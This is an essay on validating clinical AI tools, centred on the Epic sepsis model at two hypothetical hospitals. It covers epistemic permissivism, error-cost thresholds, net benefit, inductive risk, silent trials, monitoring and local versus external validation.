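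Permissivism does not amount to relativism, because a single standard that applies to everyone can allow a range of attitudes and rule out the rest. Before the test, such a standard might allow both hospital A's confidence and hospital B's. After a test in which 22 of 40 cases were caught, the standard would not allow either hospital to remain 90% confident, and both could recognize this without giving up any of their basic methods.

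Gariazzo's definitions seem to blur this distinction. They imply that people can rationally resolve a disagreement only if there is exactly one rational attitude that both could take, and that relativism is true if any deep disagreement cannot be resolved. A case with two rational attitudes might therefore seem to support relativism. But a disagreement would support relativism only if it remained rational on both sides no matter how much evidence they shared. A and B may have two rational options today and only one after the trial.

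How often permissivism applies to hospitals is debatable. An opponent could say that the record of similar tools determines how confident A and B should be before the test, so at least one of them starts with the wrong figure. This is plausible for sepsis scores, since researchers have tested several versions at many hospitals. For a new kind of tool, such as a language model that drafts treatment plans, there may be too little experience to single out one correct starting figure.

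### What survives of the four theses

The hospitals' conclusions still depend on their assumptions, but only in a weak sense. Both hospitals need assumptions to reach any conclusion, but they can test the ones on which they differ. They share the ones they cannot test, such as the general commitment not to regard themselves as radically mistaken.

Hospitals treat new tools differently, so pluralism is true as a description, and the differences can affect patients. But two hospitals that both accept patient outcomes as evidence do not have radically different epistemic systems.

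The disagreement between hospitals A and B is not a case of incommensurability, because a well-designed local test could lead either one to change its position. Incommensurability remains possible where experts are still divided after seeing all the available information. Gariazzo may also be right that some deep disagreements outside medicine cannot be resolved rationally.

Equal validity is the hardest thesis to defend. The philosopher Martin Kusch, who is sympathetic to relativism, objects that calling two systems equally valid means ranking them as tied, which requires the neutral standpoint that relativists reject. Coliva replies that most forms of relativism include some idea of equal standing, and that a theorist can make sense of it without contradiction. Whoever is right, A and B may be equally reasonable before a trial without being equally valid. They would be tied only on the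 evidence available then, by standards both accept. A hospital that kept using a tool after it failed a sound test would be less justified by those same standards.

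## Differences in values that shared evidence does not remove

Suppose that Hospital B has finished its silent trial, Hospital A has audited its own alerts, and both have found the same results as Wong and colleagues at Michigan. The hospitals agree on the definition of sepsis, which patients had it and what the tool's scores were. Hospital A still wants the alerts on because its committee thinks that missing a case of sepsis is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Hospital B still wants them off because its committee thinks that a missed case is only four times as bad, since a false alarm takes a nurse away from other patients and may lead to antibiotics that the patient doesn't need. More data on the tool's accuracy would not resolve this disagreement.

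### A threshold based on the cost of each error

Acting on an alert does harm if the patient turns out not to have sepsis, and doing nothing does harm if the patient has it. If *p* is the probability of sepsis, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of not acting is p × C(missed case). Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when

p > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(missed case)].

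C stands for harm of any kind, including financial harm, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. A's weighting gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%, and B's gives 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If a patient has a 10% risk of sepsis, A should act and B should not, even though both accept the 10% estimate.

Few people can say offhand that one error is 19 times as bad as another, but there are easier ways to ask. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, which implies a threshold of 10%. The two committees could similarly be asked how many patients a nurse should be willing to check to find one with sepsis. A would answer up to 20,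 and B up to five.

Kassirer and a co-author derived this rule in 1975, but people choosing thresholds in practice have generally not used it, according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025). One of the paper's examples is a set of guidelines on preventive treatment for healthy women at risk of breast cancer. The guidelines apply a threshold of 1.7% to every woman, whatever her age or other illnesses, and their documentation does not seem to explain why. Under the rule, a 1.7% threshold implies that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who won't. That weighting may be sensible, but it is unclear whether the guideline writers intended it.

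### Facts hidden in the cost ratio

Some disagreements about the ratio are about facts, because the harm of missing a case depends entirely on how much catching it would have helped. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a side effect in 1% of patients. They assume the side effect is as harmful as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it does more good than harm only for patients whose risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Two doctors with identical values would choose different thresholds if they had read trials of the drug with different results.

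Catching a disease early does not always help. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), a review of AI in women's reproductive health, cites a trial in which patients did not live longer when doctors started chemotherapy earlier in response to a rising blood marker for ovarian cancer. The value of a sepsis alert probably depends on how long it comes before staff suspect sepsis themselves. Among the cases the Epic model caught, Wong and colleagues found that the alert preceded the first sign of clinicians' suspicion by a median of 7.1 hours at Michigan but only 1.4 hours at Emory. Missing an alert may therefore harm a patient more at Michigan.

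A and B should settle these questions before concluding that their values differ. They may still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of preventing a death against many hours of nursing time and some needless antibiotics.

### Net benefit at Michigan

*Net benefit* combines a tool's accuracy with the cost ratio:

net benefit = true positives ÷ patients − (false positives ÷ patients) × [C(false alarm) ÷ C(missed case)]

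At Michigan, 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis. At the alert threshold that caught 60% of cases, the tool's specificity was 83%. Per encounter, it therefore caught 0.041 × 0.60 = 0.0246 cases and raised 0.959 × 0.17 = 0.163 false alarms. With A's ratio of 1/19, the net benefit is 0.0246 − 0.163 ÷ 19, or about +0.016. With B's ratio of 1/4, it is 0.0246 − 0.163 ÷ 4, or about −0.016.

| Policy | Net benefit if a missed case is 19 times as bad | Net benefit if it is 4 times as bad |
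|---|---|---|
| Act on the tool's alerts | +0.016 | −0.016 |
| Act on every patient | −0.009 | −0.199 |
| Act on no patients | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of +0.016 is as good as catching 16 cases per 1,000 encounters with no false alarms. By B's weighting, using the tool is as bad as raising about 65 false alarms per 1,000 encounters and catching no cases. "No patients" here means that staff do nothing beyond what they would do without the tool.

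Michigan had about 6.6 false alarms for each case caught, so the net benefit there is positive only if a missed case is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Staff had to check nearly eight patients to find one with sepsis, which is fewer than A's limit of 20 but more than B's limit of five. In general, alerts have a positive net benefit when their positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right) is higher than the threshold probability. At Emory and OHSU, about a quarter of the alerts were right, so A and B would both have wanted the tool there. Their difference in values matters at Michigan because 13% of the alerts there were right, which is between their thresholds of 5% and 20%.

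Hospital B could keep the tool but raise the score that triggers an alert, so that staff hear only about patients at higher risk. It might then find the alerts worth having. The hospitals would still use the tool differently, with A's staff checking more patients and B's missing more cases.

The calculation also ignores repeat alerts. If nurses have to respond to each one, a single false alarm means a series of interruptions, and A's committee might no longer think that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

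A tool's AUROC does not account for how people weigh missed cases against false positives. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare two hypothetical tests for a condition that affects 20% of patients. One has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. Both have an AUROC of 0.725. At a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test has the higher net benefit (0.169 compared with 0.098). At 20% they are tied, and above that the specific test is better. Calling either test better therefore requires a judgment about how bad each error is.

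### How much evidence is enough

Values also affect how much evidence a hospital should want before it accepts that a tool works. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that this is true of science in general. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

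After the made-up test on 20 cases, Hospital A was still 29% confident that its tool worked as well as the vendor had reported. Under the threshold rule, if withdrawing a good tool would be three times as bad as keeping a poor one, A should keep the tool as long as its confidence is above 25%. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and A should switch the tool off. The hospitals' default presumptions may therefore differ because A is more afraid of withholding a good tool and B is more afraid of using a bad one.

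The main objection, made in Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), is that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low to vaccinate a child, so a scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would give bad advice to either the doctor or the vet. A vendor that declares a sepsis tool "validated" creates the same problem, since the evidence may be good enough for an alert that sends a nurse to the bedside but not for one that orders antibiotics automatically.

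Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answers that scientists need not accept that kind of hypothesis either. But he admits that the position has serious difficulties, including that it looks nothing like ordinary science, where physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

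A stronger reply is that values affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses a study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers on three occasions, and some growths were borderline. Counting these growths as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and could lead to needlessly strict rules, while leaving them out could lead to rules that are too weak. People who see only the final count cannot undo those choices. Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of error when making such choices, although wanting a result to be true is never a reason to believe it.

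The sepsis studies contain similar choices. Wong and colleagues left out early cases without a blood count, which makes the tool appear to catch a larger share of cases. They reported how many patients they had excluded, so a hospital that disagrees with the choice can recalculate the share. According to *To hedge or not to hedge*, the philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free science on similar grounds, arguing that scientists can hedge their claims, for example by giving a range instead of a single figure or by reporting results under several standards of significance. By contrast, Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgments when they communicate their results.

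Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject the argument from inductive risk. They think science's own standards are enough to set thresholds for evidence, and that bringing in social values would make matters worse, because people disagree about those values too and may slip into wishful thinking. But they distinguish whether evidence is good enough for science from whether it is good enough for a practical decision.

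That distinction removes much of the dispute for hospitals. Switching on a sepsis tool is a practical decision, so the committee has to weigh the possible errors whether Rudner or Jeffrey is right about scientists. The dispute still matters for the studies that reach the committee. Hedging seems a good answer where researchers know they have made a choice and can show what difference it makes, as Dutta and colleagues did by testing three definitions of sepsis. It works less well for undocumented judgments about borderline records.

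### Whether the weightings are relative

The previous section rejected relativism about what the evidence justifies. A relativist might still defend relativism about values and say that 19 to 1 is right for A, 4 to 1 is right for B, and there is nothing more to discuss.

In *Moral diversity and the challenge of responsibility in AI-CDSS*, a paper on AI systems that support clinical decisions, Liedtke and Langanke (2026) distinguish *descriptive relativism*, the observation that people hold different moral norms, from *normative relativism*, the claim that moral principles are valid only relative to particular people or groups. Descriptive relativism is plainly true of hospitals, where some people may reject a medical technology as interference with nature and others may think they have a duty to use it, but this does not mean that every norm is as good as any other.

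Liedtke and Langanke argue against normative relativism. They think a doctor can be held morally responsible for following a bad recommendation only if the doctor, the patient and whoever judges the case share some standard for what the doctor should have done. Without one, only legal liability and social accountability would be left. People who want to assign moral responsibility must therefore, in their view, accept at least a *minimally shared normative standard*. They mention several candidates, including Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of medical ethics: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly.

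This argument shows that a hospital contradicts itself if it blames its staff and also says that all moral standards are relative. It does not prove that normative relativism is false, because a relativist could reply that responsibility exists only within groups that share a standard. That reply would not help A and B much, because they belong to the same profession and presumably accept all four principles.

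But the principles do not determine whether they should choose 19 or 4. Doing good favors more alerts, avoiding harm may favor fewer, and there is no formula for balancing the two. Liedtke and Langanke expect any common standard to be provisional and to need continual revision with the people it affects. It seems most plausible that a range of weightings is reasonable, though its limits are imprecise. A committee that thought an unnecessary bedside check was worse than a missed case of sepsis would be outside that range, and both A and B could explain why.

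Within the range, the hospitals can agree on what each weighting implies. B can accept that the tool is worth using at 19 to 1, and A can accept that it isn't at 4 to 1. They can also criticize each other for inconsistency. If B tolerates 15 false fall alarms for each true one, A could fairly ask why a missed fall deserves more weight than a missed case of sepsis.

### Who should choose the weighting

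A common standard could set the outer limits for risk thresholds. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues stop their analysis at a threshold of 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. The right limits depend on the condition. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), which tests screening tools for opioid misuse, uses a range from 5% to 50%, where 50% means that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that thresholds should be chosen for medical rather than statistical reasons. On that view, clinicians and patients would need to help set the range.

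If a tool has a higher net benefit than the alternatives across the whole range, hospitals do not need to agree on a weighting. If the best option changes within the range, as it does at Michigan between 5% and 20%, each hospital should have to state its weighting and its reasons before it sees its local results, so that it cannot choose a weighting to fit them. The standard could also forbid hospitals to give a missed case less weight because of the patient's race or insurance, since doing so would be hard to reconcile with acting justly.

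Fixing a single ratio for every hospital would be a mistake. A false alarm does more harm on a ward with too few nurses, and communities may reasonably differ over how much extra testing they will accept. But doctors should not set the local ratio alone. *Putting explainable AI in context* warns that leaving diagnostic thresholds entirely to medical professionals risks paternalism and overtreatment.

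*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (2025) proposes sorting AI tools into three levels of risk and deliberately gives no numerical limits, so that hospitals can adapt the scheme to their circumstances. If hospitals aren't asked to state their own numerical limits, two of them could put the same tool at different levels without noticing that they had weighed its risks differently.

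The common range and the hospital's choice are defaults for groups of patients, and individuals may want something else. In Vickers and colleagues' example, a man with school-age children may want a biopsy even at a low risk of cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may refuse one unless the risk is high. When a decision mainly affects one patient, and the hospital can ask that patient or someone speaking for them, their preference should normally override the threshold. A hospital can use its default for sepsis alerts that send a nurse to look in on someone, because it can't ask every patient how sensitive the alerts should be and the visit does little harm. But it can ask before it moves a patient to intensive care, and a patient who has refused such treatment should not receive it just because a score passed 5%.

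A patient's preference does not entitle them to whatever care they want, though. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach or bowel problem and recommends outpatient care, while an AI system flags a probable heart condition and advises admission. They argue that making the doctor or the AI more accurate would not settle every such disagreement, because the decision can also depend on the patient's values and on constraints such as the number of free beds. A patient's wish to go home and accept the risk is a good reason not to admit them. But if they want the last intensive care bed and someone else needs it more, the hospital has to apply a rule that covers both people.

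Liedtke and Langanke worry that tailoring decisions to each patient's values would make cases impossible to compare, and therefore to check. Hospitals can reduce this problem by recording why staff departed from a recommendation. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends analyzing these overrides, because a pattern may reveal patients' preferences, a medical reason the model does not account for, or an error in the model. If most patients of a certain kind decline a tool's recommendation, the hospital should reconsider the threshold it uses for them.

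## What a common standard would need to say about validation

Hospitals A and B can weigh errors differently and still accept each other's test results, provided each knows how the other ran its test. Details such as the definition of sepsis and the alert threshold affect the results, so a common standard would require hospitals to settle them before testing and publish them with the results.

### What a test result has to include

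The entries below are for a made-up sepsis tool. They illustrate how specific a hospital would need to be and are not recommended values.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | An alert sends a nurse to the bedside within 30 minutes. It does not order treatment. |
| Population | Adults in the emergency department and on the wards, but not in intensive care. Early cases without a blood count count as missed. |
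| Reference standard | Sepsis-3, with results under SEP-1 alongside |
| Alert threshold | A score of 20, chosen before the test |
| Time horizon | Sepsis within 12 hours of an alert, counted both per alert and per patient |
| Comparison with unaided clinicians | Share of cases the tool flagged before staff first ordered a culture, antibiotics or a lactate test |
| Subgroups | Results by age, sex, race and department, with the number of sepsis cases in each |
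| Failure | The tool catches fewer than half of cases, or fewer than one in ten flagged patients have sepsis |

A reference standard that depends on expert opinion needs extra care. For tools that read tissue slides, *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) suggests basing it on a consensus of several pathologists, additional laboratory tests or, where available, what later happened to the patient. A hospital that uses a consensus should also report how often the experts disagreed before reaching it.

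The time horizon can change which hospital a model seems to perform better at. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each score, the Epic model's AUROC was 0.86 at Emory and 0.82 at OHSU. When they counted sepsis at any later point in the stay, it was 0.76 at Emory and 0.79 at OHSU.

A comparison with unaided clinicians shows whether the tool adds anything to what staff already suspect, but the result depends on what counts as suspicion. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they are worried about sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A standard therefore has to list which orders count as signs of suspicion.

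Subgroup results can look more certain than they are. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a tool that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant with a swollen kidney will need surgery for an obstruction. It reported a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. But the test included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, and a tool with a true sensitivity of 54% would still catch all six about 2.5% of the time. The number of cases in each subgroup is therefore more informative here than the interval.

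A hospital also has to say what it will do if the result is unclear. Suppose the limit for failure is 50% and the tool catches 52% of cases, with a margin of error of 10 points, so it has neither passed nor failed. Hospital A would leave the alerts on while it collected more data, and Hospital B would leave them off. The standard could allow either, as long as the hospital had made the choice in advance and set a date for deciding.

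### The sequence of tests

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) sets out six stages for tools that help choose heart drugs, from development on past records to surveillance after launch. A hospital that buys a finished sepsis tool needs five kinds of evidence.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Whether the tool works outside the places where developers built it, and how much results vary | Whether it will work at the next hospital |
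| Local validation on past records | How accurate it is for this hospital's patients, and which threshold suits them | Whether the right data will reach it in time during live use |
| Silent trial | How accurate it is on live data | How staff will respond to it |
| Study of effects on care | Whether patients do better | Whether the benefit will last or occur elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Whether performance has changed since launch | Often, why it changed |

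External validation helps screen out models that perform poorly on outside data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review of deep learning studies in which most models did worse on such data. In almost a quarter of the studies, performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Local validation on past records takes little work because the outcomes are already known, but the records can mislead because they may contain information added after the tool would have needed it, such as a diagnosis a doctor entered days later. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* (2026) reports that the College of American Pathologists makes a related distinction, using *verification* for a technical check on curated data and reserving *validation* for a test of the whole process in the real clinical setting.

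A silent trial can reveal failures that testing on development data misses, as Kwong and colleagues found with their kidney tool. The tool had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the images they had collected for development. In a silent trial lasting several months, with 523 kidneys from new patients, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

Most of the problem was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team later retrained the tool using data from the first silent trial, so a fair test required new patients. In a second silent trial,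 with 711 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.91.

A test on the old images would not have exposed this fault, and the patients' doctors never saw the bad predictions. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial cannot show whether a tool saves time or changes decisions. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) notes that such a trial can also withhold predictions that staff might have acted on. Withholding them becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that the tool works, so a standard should limit the trial's length and have someone outside the project review interim results.

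A health system may lose the chance to run a clean silent trial once it relies on alerts for patient care. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts.

Studies of effects on care are the rarest of the five. Only three of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) reviewed 275 publications and found that only 13 reported measured effects on workflow, even though their selection method favored studies of real-world use.

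One reason is that a trial measuring deaths needs many patients. About 10% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in the hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8%, a randomized trial would need about 3,200 sepsis patients in each group, or 6,400 in all. The four health systems had 7,401 sepsis encounters in total. A trial that randomized whole wards would need more than 6,400 patients.

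Smaller studies are easier to run, but their results are harder to interpret. In one described by Dutta and colleagues, the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital were 44% lower after the hospital introduced alerts from Epic's sepsis model. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were more alert to sepsis may have recorded milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no lives. A standard would do better to require a good trial from the vendor or a large group of hospitals than a weak one from every hospital.

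### When to test again

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that followed four machine learning models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years. Performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year. Dutta and colleagues checked the Epic model every week and found no drift, but they followed it for less than six months.

Some changes should trigger a retest before anyone sees a drop in performance. Examples are a new version of the tool, a new laboratory machine, a merger that brings in different patients, and a new image format like the one in Toronto. Monitoring results should trigger other retests. A hospital can count alerts and missing data daily, which may reveal a broken data feed within hours. Sensitivity takes longer to measure because someone has to establish which patients had sepsis.

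Monthly sensitivity figures are too noisy at most hospitals to support a simple rule for suspending a tool. Suppose a tool catches 60% of cases and a hospital has 10 cases a month. By chance alone, the tool will catch four or fewer in about one month out of six. A rule that suspends it whenever monthly sensitivity falls below 50% would suspend a sound tool about twice a year. Adding up cases over several months avoids most of these false alarms, but it delays finding real failures.

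Somebody also has to act on the results. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development that met its criteria, and concluded that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to a way of correcting problems.

### Kelly's three promises

In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) treats reliance on a tool as a kind of contract, though not a legal one, in which the supplier makes three promises that a hospital can check.

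| Promise | Evidence | What the hospital can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| *Reliability*: the tool's stated probabilities match what happens | Sensitivity, AUROC, calibration error | Recalibrate or retrain, find the cause, possibly suspend |
| *Scope and equity*: the tool suits a stated group of patients and works across its subgroups | The same measures for each subgroup | Analyze the subgroup, recalibrate, exclude the subgroup from the stated use, possibly suspend |
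| *Shift and uncertainty*: the tool becomes less confident when a case is unlike its training data | Measures of uncertainty, and how often the tool declines to answer | Retrain, verify again, revise the stated use, possibly suspend |

The vendor or developer produces the validation evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it every year and whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. The vendor must also supply a *model card*, a document that states the intended patients, the inputs and the assumptions about workflow.

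*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between predicted and actual risk. If a tool gives 100 patients a 20% risk and 26 of them develop the condition, the gap for that group is 6 percentage points. Analysts calculate the gap for each level of risk and average the results, giving more weight to larger groups.

Kelly's example is PrISM, a prototype that screens patients referred to Denmark's national online mental health service. In data from 1,068 patients, a version of this error for tools with several possible answers was 4.10%. PrISM may also give no recommendation and pass the case to a clinician, for instance when its uncertainty is higher than in 95% of the validation cases.

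The framework covers much of what a standard needs, including who checks the tool, when they check it and what happens next. A standard would have to fix two weaknesses. Kelly defines a breach as a material change from the tool's performance at launch, but leaves hospitals to decide what counts as material. The definition also means that a tool that performed poorly at launch and did not change would never be in breach, so hospitals also need a fixed minimum like the one in the first table.

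The other weakness is in how Kelly measures uncertainty. Kelly illustrates the third promise with *negative log-likelihood*, a penalty that grows as the tool gives a lower probability to what actually happened. If a tool gives a 90% risk, the penalty is 0.11 when the patient develops the condition and 2.30 when the patient doesn't. Nobody can calculate the penalty until the outcome is known, so clinicians can't use it to decide which of today's predictions to doubt. A rising penalty may also mean that the tool has become confidently wrong, which is the opposite of what Kelly wants it to show. *Predictive entropy*, which Kelly also lists, can be calculated without the outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, it is highest at a risk of 50% and falls towards zero as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. But entropy can also be low when a tool is wrong about an unfamiliar patient, so hospitals should test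 whether high entropy picks out the cases the tool gets wrong.

### Local tests or outside evidence

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *All models are local* (2023) that recurring local validation should replace external validation. The journal version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), notes that studies of deployed models are rare, so external validation becomes the final test before launch. On this view, Hospital B is right to test every tool on its own patients, and should keep testing after its trial succeeds.

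Hospital A could reply that outside studies are larger and often better run than anything it could do itself. Their results also sometimes predict how a model will perform elsewhere. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 for its unplanned readmissions model, and five outside studies with 145,595 patients gave a combined AUROC of 0.70, according to the *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

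But even supporters of external validation do not go as far as A. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool used beyond the place where it was developed. But it also holds that researchers must repeat the validation as patients and care change, and that no tool is ever "fully validated". Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) make the same point in the title of their paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

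How much a local result should count depends largely on how much hospitals differ. Suppose many outside studies put a tool's average sensitivity at 60%, and a hospital tests it on 102 local cases. Chance alone gives the local result a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. A common statistical method combines the two figures by giving the local one a weight of

V² ÷ (V² + E²),

where V is the standard deviation of true sensitivity between hospitals and E is the local standard error. If hospitals differ little, with V at 2 points, the local result gets a weight of about 15%, and A is right to rely mainly on the outside studies. If V is 10 points, the local result gets about 80%, and B is right.

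Only tests at many hospitals can show how much a tool's performance varies between them, so supporters of shared validation and supporters of local validation need each other's evidence. The variation is probably large for sepsis tools, since the score cutoff that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems. Local tuning further strengthens the case for local validation, because a hospital that adjusts the model to its own records is running a version that nobody else has tested.

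The same study can also be both a local and an external test. Bielick and colleagues support local evaluation by citing the 2021 study of version 1 of Epic's model, which was a local test for the hospital that ran it and an external test for every other hospital. If a standard required hospitals to publish their local results in a common format, each test would add to the external evidence.

### Five principles for local evaluation

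Bielick and colleagues think that healthcare has too many evaluation frameworks and too little agreement on what an evaluation is for. They propose five principles:

- *Local*: test the tool in the setting and on the patients it is meant for.
- *Task-specific*: test the job it will do, and check that the outcome measures what matters. A tool that uses past healthcare spending or visits as a sign of illness will underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting care.
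- *Agile*: keep testing, and adjust the tool as conditions change.
- *Reflective*: record who carried out the evaluation, who paid for it and which values shaped it.
- *Community-partnered*: give patients and communities real authority over the measures and the decision to deploy.

They apply these to one radiology tool at two hospitals. At a wealthy academic center, the tool gives specialists a second opinion, so the center compares it with those specialists and tests it on complex cases. At a community hospital whose patients are mostly uninsured, it supports general radiologists who have no specialist to call. That hospital needs to test it on images from portable machines and check whether patients get results sooner. A community health board can veto the tool if it makes care worse.

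Bielick and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol cannot replace this kind of evaluation. But the example shows that only some of the hospitals' tests need to differ. Both could report sensitivity for the same condition using the same reference standard, and then add what their own use requires.

The last two principles fit the earlier conclusion that doctors should not decide alone how to weight errors. They are also far from current practice. A review of 10,880 publications on healthcare AI found that only 21 reported any community involvement. None of the five principles defines a passing result, so a hospital could follow them all and still not know whether to use the tool. Bielick and colleagues also argue that one failed deployment costs more than careful evaluation of several successful ones. That may be true, but they give no figures for either cost.

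### What testing demands of a small hospital

The number of cases needed to estimate sensitivity is

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin².

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.60 to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 369 patients who have the condition (3.84 × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 0.05²). Finding that many takes about 5,300 encounters if 7% of patients have it and about 18,400 if 2% do. These rates are close to the highest and lowest that Wong and colleagues found for sepsis.

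Dutta and colleagues' study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote. Together they had 102 Sepsis-3 cases among 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. At that rate, they would need about 20 months to reach 369 cases. A single hospital with half the cases would need more than three years, and by then the vendor may have replaced the tool. Under SEP-1, the two hospitals had only 19 cases, which would give a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

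A hospital that mainly wants to know whether a tool is failing badly can run a smaller test as a safety check. Suppose the vendor reports a sensitivity of 80%. The hospital could look at 20 cases and investigate if the tool caught 13 or fewer. This rule would detect a fall to 50% about 94% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about a sound tool 9% of the time. If 2% of encounters are cases, finding 20 takes about 1,000 encounters instead of 18,400. The rule would usually miss a fall to 70%, however, so the hospital would still need a larger sample for a precise estimate.

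Hospitals can get more precise estimates by pooling their results, and they can do so without sharing patient records, as Wong and colleagues did with findings from four health systems. But a pooled average can hide a failure at one hospital. If a tool catches 65% of cases at nine hospitals and 30% at one other, all of the same size, the pooled figure is 61.5%. Pooling works best among similar hospitals, and each should still run the 20-case check on its own results.

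A shared testing center could supply the analysts that small hospitals lack. It could write the definitions once, apply them to each hospital's records and spot problems that recur across sites. It would be less able to observe how quickly a ward draws blood or answers an alert. Bielick and colleagues favor publicly funded infrastructure of this kind, and also want vendors to provide ready-made tools for local validation. Vendors' tools would save work, but someone independent should set the definitions and the limits for failure.

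The remaining remedy is to ask for less testing where less can go wrong. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) argues that validation should match how widely a hospital will use a tool and how serious the consequences are, with no universal minimum. This suggests applying A's presumption to some tools and B's to others. A's presumption seems reasonable for a tool that suggests appointment times, since staff can easily correct a mistake. For an alert that sends a nurse to the bedside, strong results from several similar hospitals and a 20-case check might be enough. B's presumption should apply to a tool that orders treatment or rules out a disease without anyone reviewing the case.

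Bielick and colleagues go further and ask whether hospitals that cannot evaluate AI safely should use it at all. Half of critical access hospitals already used predictive AI in 2024, according to the AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap*, so a rule against such use would mean switching off many tools. It could also take them away from patients who have the least access to specialists. The rule is easier to defend if it covers only high-risk uses. For rare diseases, where even a pool of hospitals may have too few cases to evaluate a tool, Bielick and colleagues suggest limiting the tool to common conditions and leaving the rest to clinicians.

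### Language models

A language model that drafts discharge summaries has no alert threshold, and two good summaries of the same stay may not share a sentence. Hospitals can still test it if they first define what counts as an error. A checklist might include a missing diagnosis, a wrong dose and a finding that isn't in the record. Two clinicians could score each draft separately, without knowing whether a colleague or the model wrote it. Comparing the model with colleagues matters because people also leave things out.

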